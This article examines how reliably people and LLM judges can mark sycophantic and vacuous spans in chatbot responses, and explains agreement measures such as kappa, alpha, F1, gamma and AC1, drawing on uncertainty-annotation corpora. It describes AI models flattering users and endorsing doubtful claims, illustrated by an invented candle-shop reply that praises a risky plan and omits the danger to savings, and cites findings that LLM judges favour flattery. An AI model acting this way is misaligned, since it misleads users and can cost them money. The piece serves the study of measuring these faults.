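# Can People or Models Reliably Mark Sycophancy and Vacuity in Spans of Text?

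## What it means to mark sycophancy or vacuity in a text

Sycophancy and vacuity are faults in the output of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A response is sycophantic when it flatters, agrees with or affirms the user beyond what the facts or an independent judgment support. Text is vacuous when it adds little or no information for the reader's purpose because it is vague, generic or redundant. Readers who complain of either fault usually have particular words in mind, such as a compliment in the first line or a closing paragraph that would fit any answer. It is less clear whether other readers would point to the same words. This matters because developers can count these faults, or train a model to avoid them, only as well as people or programs can find them.

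### Spans, annotators and guidelines

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) defines annotation as adding something to raw data to make it usable for a later task. The annotator may be a person or a language model. A model prompted to label or score text is called an LLM judge. Annotators follow guidelines, which are written rules on what to mark, where a mark starts and ends, and how to settle hard cases. A span is a continuous stretch of text, from one word to several sentences long.

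*LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the task of marking spans in a text. The annotator receives the text, a set of categories, guidelines and, for some tasks, a source to check the text against. The annotator returns a list of marks, each with a start position, an end position, a category and optionally a reason. An annotator needs the original sentence to mark translation errors, but can mark propaganda techniques in a news article from the article alone.

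Sycophancy, like a translation error, can't be judged from the text alone. Whether "You're right" is sycophantic depends on what the user claimed and whether the claim is true, so the annotator needs at least the user's message and often some knowledge of the subject. The annotator also needs the user's question to judge vacuity, though this is less obvious. For example, a sentence explaining what "break even" means helps a novice but is padding for an accountant.

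In its older sense, sycophancy is calculated insincerity for personal gain, which assumes a human being with a motive (Batzner, Stocker et al., 2025, *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*). Annotators cannot see a motive in a text, and most current research drops it from the definition. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim et al., 2026), a review of 70 papers, treats sycophancy as a pattern in what models write, because nobody can observe a model's intent in most experiments. Definitions differ on which patterns count, but most include the idea of excess, so agreeing with a correct claim is not sycophantic under them.

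Vacuity has no research literature under that name. The closest work is on "slop", the popular term for low-quality text that seems to come from an AI. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people with backgrounds in writing, journalism, linguistics, philosophy and language technology what makes a text slop, and sorted the answers into codes. Three of the codes, density, relevance and repetition, cover most of what vacuity means here. Density is the amount of substantive content relative to the length of the text, and the researchers counted vagueness under it. Relevance is how well the content fits the task. Slop also includes factual errors, bias and awkward tone, so a text can be slop without being vacuous.

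A vacuous sentence can be true. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two answers to a question about the benefits of exercise. One explains that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The other says that exercise helps with weight, supports health and enhances well-being. The second answer is true but vague, and the researchers suggest that people who rate responses penalise vague statements less because they are harder to refute.

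### A candle shop

This invented exchange contains both sycophancy and vacuity. A user writes: "I'm putting my savings into a candle shop. I've worked out that it will break even in a month. Smart, right?" The model replies: "What a brilliant and brave idea! Breaking even in a month is realistic. Success depends on many factors, and planning is important. Start by registering the business and choosing a supplier."

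Each of the four sentences in the reply poses a different problem. The first is praise. The second endorses a doubtful claim in a sober tone. The third is nearly empty. The fourth gives useful advice but leaves out the risk to the user's savings, and an annotator has no obvious words to mark for that omission.

### What one score per response leaves out

Developers commonly train chatbots with the help of a reward model, a second model that learns from human or machine judgments to score responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard recipe, in which a judge chooses between two responses to the same prompt. The reward model gives each response a single score, r, and converts the difference into a probability that the judge would choose the first: P = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives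 about 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise −log P for the response the judge chose, which in practice widens the gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses. The developer then trains the chatbot to write responses that score highly. Although the reward model processes every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response, the score usually comes from its output at the last one. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the standard recipe discards the outputs at all earlier tokens.

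Suppose a judge prefers the candle-shop reply to a curt refusal because the reply's last sentence gives the user somewhere to start. The data record the choice but not the reason, so the praise and the endorsement get credit too. From many thousands of pairs, a reward model can learn roughly which features go with being chosen. But it learns this by correlation, so it can also come to reward a feature that merely accompanies good answers.

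There is some evidence that this happens. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote responses to strengthen one feature at a time, then compared the choices of several models with the majority vote of three people. On vagueness, the reward models differed from the human majority in more than half of the pairs. On sycophancy, the reward models favoured the flattering version about as often as people did, while LLM judges chose it in roughly 75 to 85 per cent of cases, against about 50 per cent for people. So both faults can get into reward data, but sycophancy does so mainly when a language model replaces the human judge.

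Human preferences favour agreement only mildly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded responses in three collections of human preferences for how far they validated the user. The chosen response was more often the more validating of the pair than the less validating, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but ties were the most common outcome in all three collections. The preference for validation was often strongest where the user was right. These results weaken the claim that models learn to flatter because people reward flattery. The researchers also suggest that people may reward agreement for good reasons, because a collection is full of valid claims, and still teach the model to favour agreement even when the user is wrong.

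Marking the offending words would narrow this down. In the candle-shop reply, it could separate "Breaking even in a month is realistic" from the advice about suppliers, which a single score cannot do. It would also help with evaluation. If a new version of the chatbot drops the praise but keeps the endorsement, a yes-or-no sycophancy label may well stay at "yes", and the developer would not learn what changed. Kasner and colleagues argue more generally that single scores are useful for ranking systems but too crude to show what is wrong with a text.

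*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of span feedback in training. Annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked in pairs of responses from a small Llama model, ticked reasons from a list, and chose the better response. The model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and the researchers trained it to prefer each rewritten version to the one before. In human comparisons, the resulting model had an Elo rating of 1634, compared with 1465 for a model trained only on the choices between responses. Annotation with highlights took only slightly longer, at 455 seconds per pair compared with 419 for a plain choice.

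The experiment had no arm in which the model rewrote its responses without marks, so part of the gain may come from the rewriting itself. The result also bears more on vacuity than on sycophancy, because the list of reasons for disliking a passage included that it adds nothing useful, repeats itself or feels generic, but did not include flattery.

More troubling for the present question, annotators barely agreed on which exact spans to mark or why, even though they agreed moderately on which response was better. CH-Wang and colleagues are not much worried by this, because nobody had asked the annotators to mark every good or bad passage, so leaving a sentence unmarked did not mean approving of it. That seems a fair defence of how they used the data. For the same reason, the experiment cannot settle whether people trying to mark every instance of one defined fault would mark the same places.

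### Where published sycophancy labels sit

Most published sycophancy labels apply to whole responses. *SyPS* (2026) labels a response 1 if it uncritically endorses the user's belief or framing and 0 if it does not. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) splits sycophancy into five behaviours, including emotional validation and accepting the user's framing, but an annotator or LLM judge still marks each behaviour as present or absent in the response as a whole. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) also judges the whole response, but breaks the judgment into steps: the user must give a cue, the response must shift towards it, and the shift must make the response less grounded in truth and evidence.

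Bhattacharjee and colleagues come closer to a finer unit. Their LLM judge grades how the response treats each of the user's claims, using seven types that range from strong challenge to explicit validation and include omission. When a message contains several claims, the most serious failure becomes the label for the whole response. Before that step, each grade applies to a claim in the user's message, not to specific words in the reply. For the candle shop, a grade could record that the reply validated the one-month forecast, but not which words did so.

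An exception is *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026), which examines the reasoning that some models write before they answer. The models faced science questions to which the user had suggested a wrong answer. For each sentence, Duszenko had the model continue its reasoning twenty times from just before the sentence and twenty times from just after it, and compared how often it reached the correct answer. A sentence counted as a sycophantic anchor if including it lowered the share of correct answers by 50 percentage points or more. In one case, the user had mentioned that a tsunami destroyed a grandmother's village, and the anchor was the sentence in which the model gave the village as a reason to choose "tidal waves".

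These labels mark places in the text, but nobody assigned them by reading. They record how a sentence affects the model's final answer, not how it strikes a reader; the largest group of anchors, 41 per cent, consisted of plausible but false reasoning. The method also needs a question with a known right answer, so it can't be used to judge whether "brilliant and brave" is excessive praise.

### Agreement and correctness

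Evidence about spans therefore has to come partly from neighbouring tasks, and any such evidence raises separate questions of reliability and validity. Harvey and colleagues treat annotation as a form of measurement, in which researchers define a concept, turn the definition into an instrument (for annotation, the task and its guidelines), apply it to each text, and check the results for reliability and validity. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if the label captures what it is supposed to capture.

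Annotation projects mostly check reliability by measuring inter-annotator agreement, the degree to which annotators working independently give the same labels to the same text. High agreement suggests clear guidelines, as James explains in *Counting on Consensus* (2026), while low agreement can point to vague instructions, too little training or a task on which people differ. Agreement is convenient to measure because it requires only that several annotators label the same text, whereas checking correctness requires the correct answers that the annotation is meant to supply.

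Annotators can agree and still all be wrong. Suppose annotators of the candle-shop reply were told to mark every sentence that ends in an exclamation mark as sycophantic. They would agree perfectly, all marking the first sentence and missing the endorsement that might cost the user money. The same rule would make them mark deserved congratulations on passing an exam. Harvey and colleagues describe more realistic cases, in which annotators share a misreading of the concept or follow an ambiguous instruction in the same way.

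The validity of sycophancy measurements is in doubt even for whole responses. SycEval, a benchmark that tests whether models give in when a user disputes a fact, ranks Google's Gemini the most sycophantic of the models it covers. ELEPHANT, which Cheng and colleagues built around personal advice, ranks Gemini the least sycophantic. Both results could be repeatable. Ye and colleagues attribute the reversal to the two benchmarks measuring different behaviours under one name, and if they are right, better agreement within either benchmark would not remove it. Batzner and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that sycophancy is something people perceive, yet research on it had not tested what people perceive as sycophantic.

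Marking spans reliably requires annotators to agree on three things: which places to mark, what label to give them, and where each span begins and ends. They may disagree on the place, as when one marks the second sentence of the candle-shop reply and another, who thinks a month is plausible, leaves it alone. They may also mark the same place but label it differently. One might label "Success depends on many factors, and planning is important" as vacuity, while another labels it as sycophancy because they think it soothes the user when a warning was due. Disagreement about boundaries hardly arises for whole responses, where the item is given in advance, but it does for spans. If one annotator marks "brilliant and brave" and another marks the whole sentence around it, they may have found the same fault and given it the same label, but their marks share 19 of 32 characters.

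## How agreement on spans is calculated

If one annotator marks "brilliant and brave" in the candle-shop reply and another marks "What a brilliant and brave idea!", their agreement is 0, 1 or somewhere in between, depending on the formula. The formulas differ mainly in what counts as one decision and in their estimate of how much agreement is due to chance.

### Kappa and its fixed units

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. They would agree on some items even if both were guessing. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give the example of a set of utterances made up of 95 per cent statements and 5 per cent requests for information. Two annotators who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on 90.5 per cent of them.

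A chance-corrected coefficient subtracts this expected agreement. The best known is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Aₒ is the observed agreement, and Aₑ is the agreement expected if each annotator labelled at random but at their own usual rate. If the two annotators mark shares p₁ and p₂ of the items, then Aₑ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

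The kappa formula requires a list of items that both annotators judged, including those that neither marked. Annotators who place spans freely have no such list, so Kasner and colleagues rule out kappa for their tasks. *Annotation of Emotion Carriers in Personal Narratives* (2020), in which annotators picked out the fragments of a story that carry emotion, rejects kappa for the same reason. One could list every possible span, from single words to the entire reply, which gives 496 spans for the 31-word candle-shop reply. The two annotators would then agree on the 494 spans that neither marked, a raw agreement of 99.6 per cent, but kappa would be very slightly below zero because they never chose the same span.

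The usual solution is to divide the text into units first. If the units are words, each annotator has made 31 yes-or-no decisions. Both marked the same three words, one marked three more, and neither marked the remaining 25, so Aₒ = 28/31 ≈ 0.903. Their marking rates are 3/31 and 6/31, which gives Aₑ = (3/31)(6/31) + (28/31)(25/31) ≈ 0.747, and κ ≈ 0.156/0.253 ≈ 0.62. If the units are sentences, both annotators marked the first and neither marked the other three, so kappa is 1. Both figures are correct, but a kappa for spans means little unless the study states which units it used.

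Word-level kappa also gives long spans more weight than short ones. An annotator who marks a nine-word sentence has probably made one choice, but the formula counts it as nine. Annotators differ a good deal in how long their spans are. In *MockConf* (2025), a dataset of student interpreting, one annotator's spans were nearly twice as long as those of the others. When two people annotated the same recording, kappa for the labels on individual tokens was 0.41 in the original speech and 0.25 in the interpretation.

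### Alpha and sets of labels

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average distance between annotators' labels for the same item. Dₑ is the average distance between labels drawn at random from all the annotators' labels. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. If the distance is 0 for identical labels and 1 for different ones, alpha is very close to kappa. For the words of the candle-shop reply, alpha is also 0.62.

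The remaining difference is that alpha pools the annotators' marking rates, whereas kappa keeps them separate. Artstein and Poesio prefer pooling for testing whether a procedure is reproducible, since other people will usually annotate the rest of the data. They add that the choice rarely changes the result much and matters less with more annotators.

Alpha is most useful when labels can partly agree. For example, one annotator might label "Success depends on many factors, and planning is important" as vacuity, while another labels it as both vacuity and sycophancy. A common distance for such sets of labels is MASI (Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items), which uses two values. The first is the Jaccard distance, 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, which is 1/2 here because the annotators share one label out of two. The second is 0 if the sets are identical, 1/3 if one contains the other, 2/3 if they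 overlap but neither contains the other, and 1 if they have nothing in common.

Artstein and Poesio multiply the two distances, which gives 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) instead describes MASI as a similarity, the Jaccard index multiplied by a penalty factor. If the factor for a subset is 2/3, the similarity is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 and the distance is 2/3. The same pair of labels is therefore a near-agreement under the first formula and mostly a disagreement under the second, so a study that uses alpha with MASI needs to give its formula.

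### F1 for exact and partial matches

F1 avoids the problem of unmarked items by ignoring them. It treats one annotator's spans as predictions and the other's as the answer key. Precision, P, is the share of the first annotator's spans that match one of the second's. Recall, R, is the share of the second annotator's spans that match one of the first's. Their harmonic mean is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Swapping which annotator is treated as the reference swaps precision and recall, so F1 stays the same. BioScope, a collection of biomedical texts with marked uncertainty cues, reports its agreement as F1.

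The score then depends on what counts as a match. Exact-match F1 requires the same start and end. *CuRIAM* (2023), which marks language about interpretation in US Supreme Court opinions, reports both this and a lenient version in which any overlap counts if the category is the same. Overlap F1 gives partial credit, so it lies between the two. In Kasner and colleagues' version, precision is the share of each of the first annotator's spans that the matching span covers, averaged over those spans. Recall is the same average for the second annotator's spans. In the candle shop example, the longer span covers all three words of "brilliant and brave", so P = 3/3 = 1. The shorter span covers three of the sentence's six words, so R = 3/6 = 0.5, and F1 = 2 × 0.5 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67.

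| Measure applied to the same two marks | Score |
|---|---|
| Kappa, every possible span as an item | about 0 |
| Exact-match F1 | 0 |
| Kappa, words as items | 0.62 |
| Overlap F1, counted in words | 0.67 |
| Overlap F1, counted in characters | 0.75 |
| F1 where any overlap counts | 1 |
| Kappa, sentences as items | 1 |

Papers use "soft F1" to mean different things. In *Annotation of Emotion Carriers in Personal Narratives*, it means that partial overlaps earn partial credit. Kasner and colleagues give partial credit in both their versions of F1, and use "soft" for the one that doesn't require the two spans to have the same category.

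The word-level kappa and the overlap F1 are close because kappa approaches F1 over words as the amount of unmarked text grows. If both annotators mark a words, the first alone marks another b, and the second alone marks another c, this F1 is 2a / (2a + b + c). If the reply were ten times as long, with the same two marks, kappa would be 0.66. If it were only the first sentence, kappa would be 0, because one annotator would have marked every word and so distinguished nothing. F1 is 0.67 for the actual reply and would be the same for the longer and shorter versions.

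F1 therefore suits short marks in long texts. It's less trustworthy when annotators mark much of the text, because it doesn't correct for chance. Two people who each marked a random half of the words would score about 0.5. Correcting F1 for chance is not straightforward, because it requires deciding how many spans a random annotator would place, how long they would be and where they could go. *Estimating Agreement by Chance for Sequence Annotation* (2024) describes estimating chance agreement for span-marking tasks as an open problem.

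### Unitizing alpha and gamma

Two coefficients try to correct for chance agreement on freely placed spans. Krippendorff's unitizing alpha keeps the form 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ but measures disagreement by length. Where two spans overlap, the disagreement is the sum of the squared lengths of the parts that only one annotator marked. The longer candle-shop span extends two words to the left of the shorter one and one word to the right, so the disagreement is 2² + 1² = 5. If the second annotator had marked nothing, it would have been 3² = 9. Artstein and Poesio explain that this coefficient does not allow one annotator's spans to overlap, so it can't handle a sycophantic phrase marked inside a vacuous sentence unless researchers compute it separately for each label.

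*Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026) does compute it that way. Agreement ranged from 0.454 for passages on procedural history to 0.879 for those on background facts. The researchers also calculated a partial-credit F1, which rose for three of the labels when they expanded the spans to whole sentences. Some of the disagreement on those labels was therefore about where a passage began or ended.

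Gamma, which Mathet and colleagues introduced in 2015, first works out which span of one annotator corresponds to which span of the other. Each possible pairing has a cost, made up of a difference in position and a difference in category, and a span left without a partner has a fixed cost. In the usual version, the cost for position is

((difference between the starts + difference between the ends) / (sum of the two lengths))²

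times the fixed cost of an unpaired span. For the candle shop this is ((2 + 1) / (3 + 6))² = 1/9, so the disagreement about boundaries costs a ninth as much as leaving one span unpaired. The program chooses the set of pairings with the lowest total cost, which Mathet and colleagues call the disorder, and compares it with the average disorder after random rearrangement of the annotators' own marks:

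γ = 1 − (observed disorder / expected disorder)

A gamma of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. Negative values have no lower limit. Gamma improves on F1 by correcting for chance, and it can also give some credit to marks that lie close together without touching. But its value depends on how the researchers weigh position against category, so two gammas are comparable only if the settings match.

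Gamma is also undefined when either annotator has marked nothing, which is a serious problem for faults that most responses may not contain. Kasner and colleagues leave such texts out of gamma and score them separately as 1 / (1 + the number of spans the other annotator marked). The score is 1 if the other annotator also marked nothing, 1/2 if they marked one span, and 1/4 if they marked three.

This fills the gap but does not correct for chance agreement. For example, suppose that two annotators both mark 2 of 100 responses, each marks another 4 alone, and neither marks the remaining 90. If each response marked by only one annotator contains a single marked span, the average score for the 98 responses where at least one annotator marked nothing is (90 × 1 + 8 × 0.5) / 98 ≈ 0.96. That score suggests excellent agreement, although the annotators found the same fault in only 2 of the 10 responses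 where either saw one.

### When the label is rare

The same 100 responses show how strongly prevalence affects the coefficients. Raw agreement on whether a response contains the fault is 92 per cent. Each annotator marks 6 per cent of the responses, so Aₑ = 0.06² + 0.94² = 0.887, and κ = (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) ≈ 0.29. If each annotator had marked half of the responses and the two had still disagreed on 8, kappa would have been 0.84.

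Many researchers see this as a defect in kappa and prefer Gwet's AC1. It has the same form but a different chance term, which *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives for K categories as

Aₑ = (1 / (K − 1)) × Σ πₖ(1 − πₖ)

where πₖ is the share of all labels that fall in category k. With two categories this reduces to 2p(1 − p), where p is the prevalence, and it can never exceed 0.5. In the example it is 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.113, so AC1 = (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113) ≈ 0.91.

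Gaps of this size occur in real data. Annotators in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) answered yes to one yes-or-no question in only 11.8 per cent of cases, and their agreement on that question was 0.411 by kappa and 0.846 by AC1. Shaib and colleagues also report AC1 well above kappa for most of their slop codes.

One argument for AC1 is that kappa overstates chance agreement when the feature being marked is rare. At a prevalence of 6 per cent, kappa attributes 89 points of the 92 per cent agreement to chance, as if the annotators had been guessing. But someone who reads a plain answer about train times and finds no flattery in it isn't guessing. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013) also found AC1 more stable than kappa on diagnoses of personality disorder in 67 patients, though Gwet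 was one of the researchers. Menzner and Leidner cite simulations by others in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than kappa-type coefficients.

The argument against AC1 is that a high value may be almost no evidence of agreement on the rare label. Menzner and Leidner point out that AC1 can be positive even when annotators mark at random. In the example, two people who each marked a random 6 per cent of the responses would have an expected AC1 of about 0.87. If they never marked the same response, it would still be 0.86.

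| Marked by both | By one only | By neither | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 90 | 92% | 0.29 | 0.91 |
| 46 | 8 | 46 | 92% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 0 | 12 | 88 | 88% | −0.06 | 0.86 |

For two categories, 2p(1 − p) is the share of items on which random annotators would *disagree*. This share is small when a label is rare, so AC1 subtracts very little.

Artstein and Poesio defend kappa's low values because they take reliability to mean being able to tell the categories apart. When nearly everything belongs to one category, annotators can agree often without being able to do this. They show that for a rare label, kappa is close to the share of one annotator's marks that the other also made. Here that share is 2 out of 6, or 0.33, and a correction of 0.04 lowers it to 0.29. On this view, kappa is low because the annotators mostly failed to mark the same responses.

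This seems right for sycophancy and vacuity, at least where the marks are the product. A developer who wants to train a model on sycophantic spans needs repeatable marks, and 90 shared blanks do not help with that. Shared blanks can matter for other purposes, as in Menzner and Leidner's example of an aircraft inspection, where the boxes that engineers leave unticked are part of the finding. They recommend choosing the main coefficient before seeing the results and reporting it with raw agreement, the prevalence of each label and at least one alternative coefficient. Splitting raw agreement in two also helps. In the example with 90 shared blanks, agreement on marked responses is 2 × 2 / (6 + 6) ≈ 0.33, and agreement on unmarked ones is 2 × 90 / (94 + 94) ≈ 0.96. These two figures explain both the low kappa and the high AC1.

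### Where 0.667 and 0.80 come from

Studies often call agreement acceptable when alpha or kappa reaches 0.80, and good enough for tentative conclusions above 0.667. Artstein and Poesio trace these thresholds to Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis. Computational linguists adopted them after an influential 1996 paper by Carletta. Krippendorff offered the lower figure very cautiously, and later called even 0.80 "a pretty low standard". Neither number is based on how much harm a given amount of disagreement would do.

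Landis and Koch proposed a different convention in 1977, calling values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, they acknowledged that the bands were arbitrary. The word-level kappa of 0.62 for the candle-shop reply is substantial by their convention but too low even for tentative conclusions by the other.

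The thresholds for one coefficient also do not apply to others. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* says that the Landis and Koch bands are inappropriate for AC1 because AC1 values are not comparable with kappa values. James notes that F1 and gamma have no standard scale.

The value of alpha itself depends on how the researcher measures the distance between annotations. Artstein and Poesio asked people to mark the stretch of dialogue that a word such as "that" referred to. Comparing the marked stretches as sets of words gave alphas between 0.45 and 0.55. Comparing where the stretches began and ended in the whole dialogue gave 0.998 and 0.999, because everyone had marked something near the pronoun and the dialogue was long. Measuring those positions relative to the pronoun gave 0.167 and 0.122. The same annotations would therefore pass a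 threshold of 0.80 under the second measure and fail it under the other two.

Artstein and Poesio think 0.80 is a sensible cutoff for agreement if there has to be one, since in their own projects only values above that ensured annotation of reasonable quality. But they doubt that one cutoff suits every purpose, and they note that corpora with agreement around 0.7 have been useful in discourse research.

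### What a span study should report

The candle-shop annotators could disagree about more than one boundary. Suppose the first marks "brilliant and brave" as sycophancy and the third sentence as vacuity. The second marks the first, second and third sentences, all as sycophancy. An F1 that requires identical boundaries and labels would be 0, since no mark passes both tests. That score would hide a good deal of common ground, which separate figures can recover:

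- **Finding.** Two of the first annotator's two spans overlap with two of the second's three, whatever their labels, so P = 1, R = 2/3 and F1 = 0.8.
- **Labelling.** Of the two matched pairs, one has the same label. With enough pairs, kappa or alpha is appropriate here, because a matched pair is a fixed item.
- **Boundaries.** One matched pair has identical boundaries and the other has an overlap F1 of 0.67, so the average is 0.83.
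- **Prevalence.** The first annotator marked 12 of the 31 words and the second marked 22. A full study would give this for each label, together with the share of responses that contain any mark.

Each kind of disagreement calls for a different fix. Low agreement on finding spans suggests that annotators understand the fault differently or overlook instances of it, while low agreement on labels suggests that they confuse two categories. If only the boundaries differ, a rule such as "mark the whole sentence" may be enough. Reports should give the number of matched pairs alongside the figures for labels and boundaries, since those figures leave out every span that only one annotator found.

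*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) gives a breakdown of this kind for translation errors. F1 between human annotators was 0.51 when any overlap counted as a match, 0.43 when agreement was scored by shared characters, and 0.37 for mistranslations, the most common type of error. It was 0.10 for deciding that a passage had no errors. The annotators often failed to mark the same errors, so boundaries account for only a small part of the disagreement.

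Each figure also needs a confidence interval, as James advises, particularly when the fault is rare. In the example of 100 responses, only ten were marked at all, and the standard large-sample formula gives the kappa of 0.29 a 95 per cent interval of roughly −0.07 to 0.65. Krippendorff's rule of thumb, which Artstein and Poesio report, is to collect enough items that each category would produce at least five agreements by chance. Two annotators who each mark 6 per cent of responses would both mark 0.36 per cent of them by chance, so meeting the rule takes about 1,400 responses.

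## What projects marking uncertainty cues achieved

Linguists have marked uncertainty in texts for about two decades, and their projects give a good idea of what careful span annotation can achieve. Annotators usually mark the cue, which is the word or phrase that signals uncertainty, and its scope, which is the part of the sentence the cue affects. In "He is tired and may leave", the cue is "may" and the scope is "may leave". The task resembles marking flattery or padding because annotators look for a few words at a time in texts where most sentences contain nothing to mark.

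### The BioScope corpus

BioScope is a collection of more than 20,000 biomedical sentences marked for negation and for uncertainty, which its makers call speculation. Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues (*The BioScope corpus*, 2008) built it to help programs that extract facts from medical texts, since such a program should not record "possible pneumonia" as pneumonia. The sentences come from 1,954 radiology reports, 1,273 abstracts and nine full papers. Between 13 and 19 per cent of the sentences contain speculation, depending on the type of text.

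Two linguistics students marked every text independently. Vincze, the chief linguist, wrote the guidelines before they started and revised them several times as the students ran into new problems. The students were not allowed to discuss their annotations with each other, but they could ask Vincze questions, and there were regular meetings about recurring difficulties. Once both had finished a set of texts, Vincze resolved their disagreements.

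The central rule was to mark the smallest possible cue and the largest possible scope. A cue was normally one word. The students marked a longer phrase only if its words did not express uncertainty on their own, as in "raises the question of". They marked "may indicate" as two cues because each word expresses uncertainty on its own. The scope was the largest grammatical unit the cue could affect. A verb's scope usually ended with the clause, so "These findings might be chronic and may represent reactive airways disease" has two scopes, "might be chronic" and "may represent reactive airways disease". An adjective before a noun, as in "possible pyelonephritis", covered only the noun phrase, but "possible" after "is" covered the whole sentence.

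The largest-scope rule also settled cases that careful reading could not. In "Mild viral or reactive airways disease is detected", the disease may be mild whatever its type, or mild only if it is viral. The context rarely shows which is meant, so the students had to include "mild" in the scope either way. Such a rule makes annotators mark the same span even if they understand the sentence differently.

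The table gives F1 between the two students on a scale from 0 to 100. The figures for full scope use exact matches.

| What the students marked | Clinical records | Abstracts | Full papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speculation cues | 84.0 | 79.1 | 77.6 |
| Speculation, full scope | 81.9 | 76.7 | 62.5 |
| Negation cues | 90.7 | 91.5 | 79.4 |
| Negation, full scope | 76.3 | 92.5 | 70.9 |

These are good scores for spans that annotators place freely, though roughly one speculation cue in five had no match in the other student's work. Scope was hardest in full papers, where sentences are long. The students' agreement there was 75.5 on where a speculative scope began and 82.4 on where it ended, but 62.5 on both ends together. Negation was easier than speculation in every case except scope in clinical records. Vincze and colleagues explain that speculation has more possible cue words, and that a smaller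 share of those words' uses are real cues.

The word "or" is an extreme example of a cue that depends on the type of text. It signalled speculation in 98 per cent of its uses in clinical records but only 9 per cent in abstracts. A radiologist who writes "viral or reactive airways disease" has not decided between two diagnoses, while a biologist who writes "or" is usually listing alternatives. The meaning of other words depends on the sentence. "Appear" signals doubt in "appears to be", but not in a statement that larvae appear two days late. A program that highlighted every word on a list of cues would therefore do well on the radiology reports and badly on the abstracts.

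Measured against the final version of the speculation cues, one of the two students scored between 91 and 92 and the other between 81 and 90. Vincze and colleagues attributed the difference to the first student's greater experience with scientific texts. Both students' scores are somewhat inflated because the final version automatically included everything they had agreed on. But when the researchers compared random samples of those agreed sentences with Vincze's own annotation, at least 95 per cent of the cues and scopes matched, so shared errors seem to have been rare.

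It is less clear how well others could reproduce these results. In *Corpus Annotation as a Scientific Task*, Scott, Barone and Koeling criticize annotation studies in general for using too few annotators, who are often not independent, and guidelines that keep changing. BioScope fits much of that description. In *Speculation and negation annotation in natural language texts* (2010), Vincze replies in effect that the changes are unavoidable, because many difficulties emerge only once people start annotating. For example, "if" has several senses, and the guidelines had to specify which ones counted. Both points seem right, and together they suggest that the BioScope scores show what a small supervised team can achieve, rather than what two strangers would achieve with the final guidelines.

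### Negation in German interviews

*InterView-C* (Schrottenbacher, Hammerla and colleagues, 2026), a newer project, obtained similar results with different annotators and spoken German. Three annotators marked negation cues and their scopes in 1,422 sentences from survey interviews, with two annotators on nearly every sentence. Krippendorff's alpha, counted by word, was 0.87 for cues and 0.81 for scope, both above the strictest of the usual thresholds.

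The figure for scope covers only the 254 negations for which both annotators marked exactly the same cue. The final data contain 342 negations, and for 76 of them only one annotator supplied the cue. Even where the cues matched, the two scopes were identical in only 59 to 75 per cent of cases, depending on the pair of annotators. Much of the difference came from one annotator's habit of marking wider scopes than another, with 94 words that only the first included and 15 that only the second did.

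The researchers also tried models that others had trained on a German translation of BioScope. In finding negation cues in the interviews, models trained on the abstracts scored an F1 of 58 and those trained on the full papers scored 26, compared with 88 for a model trained on the interviews themselves. Translation and differences between guidelines probably explain part of the gap. Still, "not" and "no" are among the most stable cues, so if models transfer poorly even on these, a model trained on marks of flattery in one kind of conversation would probably not work well in another.

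### Two sets of guidelines for the same abstracts

High agreement within a project doesn't show that another team would have chosen the same rules. BioScope allows an unusual test of this, because 958 of its abstracts are also in the Genia Event corpus, whose annotators labelled uncertainty and negation without marking cues or scopes. They identified biological events, such as the activation of a gene, and then labelled each event as certain, probable or doubtful, and as existing or not.

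Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues (2011), in *Linguistic scope-based and biological event-based speculation and negation annotations*, compared the BioScope and Genia corpora. They counted the two as agreeing on speculation whenever a word expressing an event marked "probable" in Genia lay inside a speculative scope in BioScope, and did the same for negation. By this fairly generous test, the corpora agreed in 48 per cent of cases. The published counts give an F1 of about 60 for negation and 40 for speculation. The comparison leaves out the events that Genia's annotators marked as doubtful, only 17 per cent of which fell inside a speculative scope.

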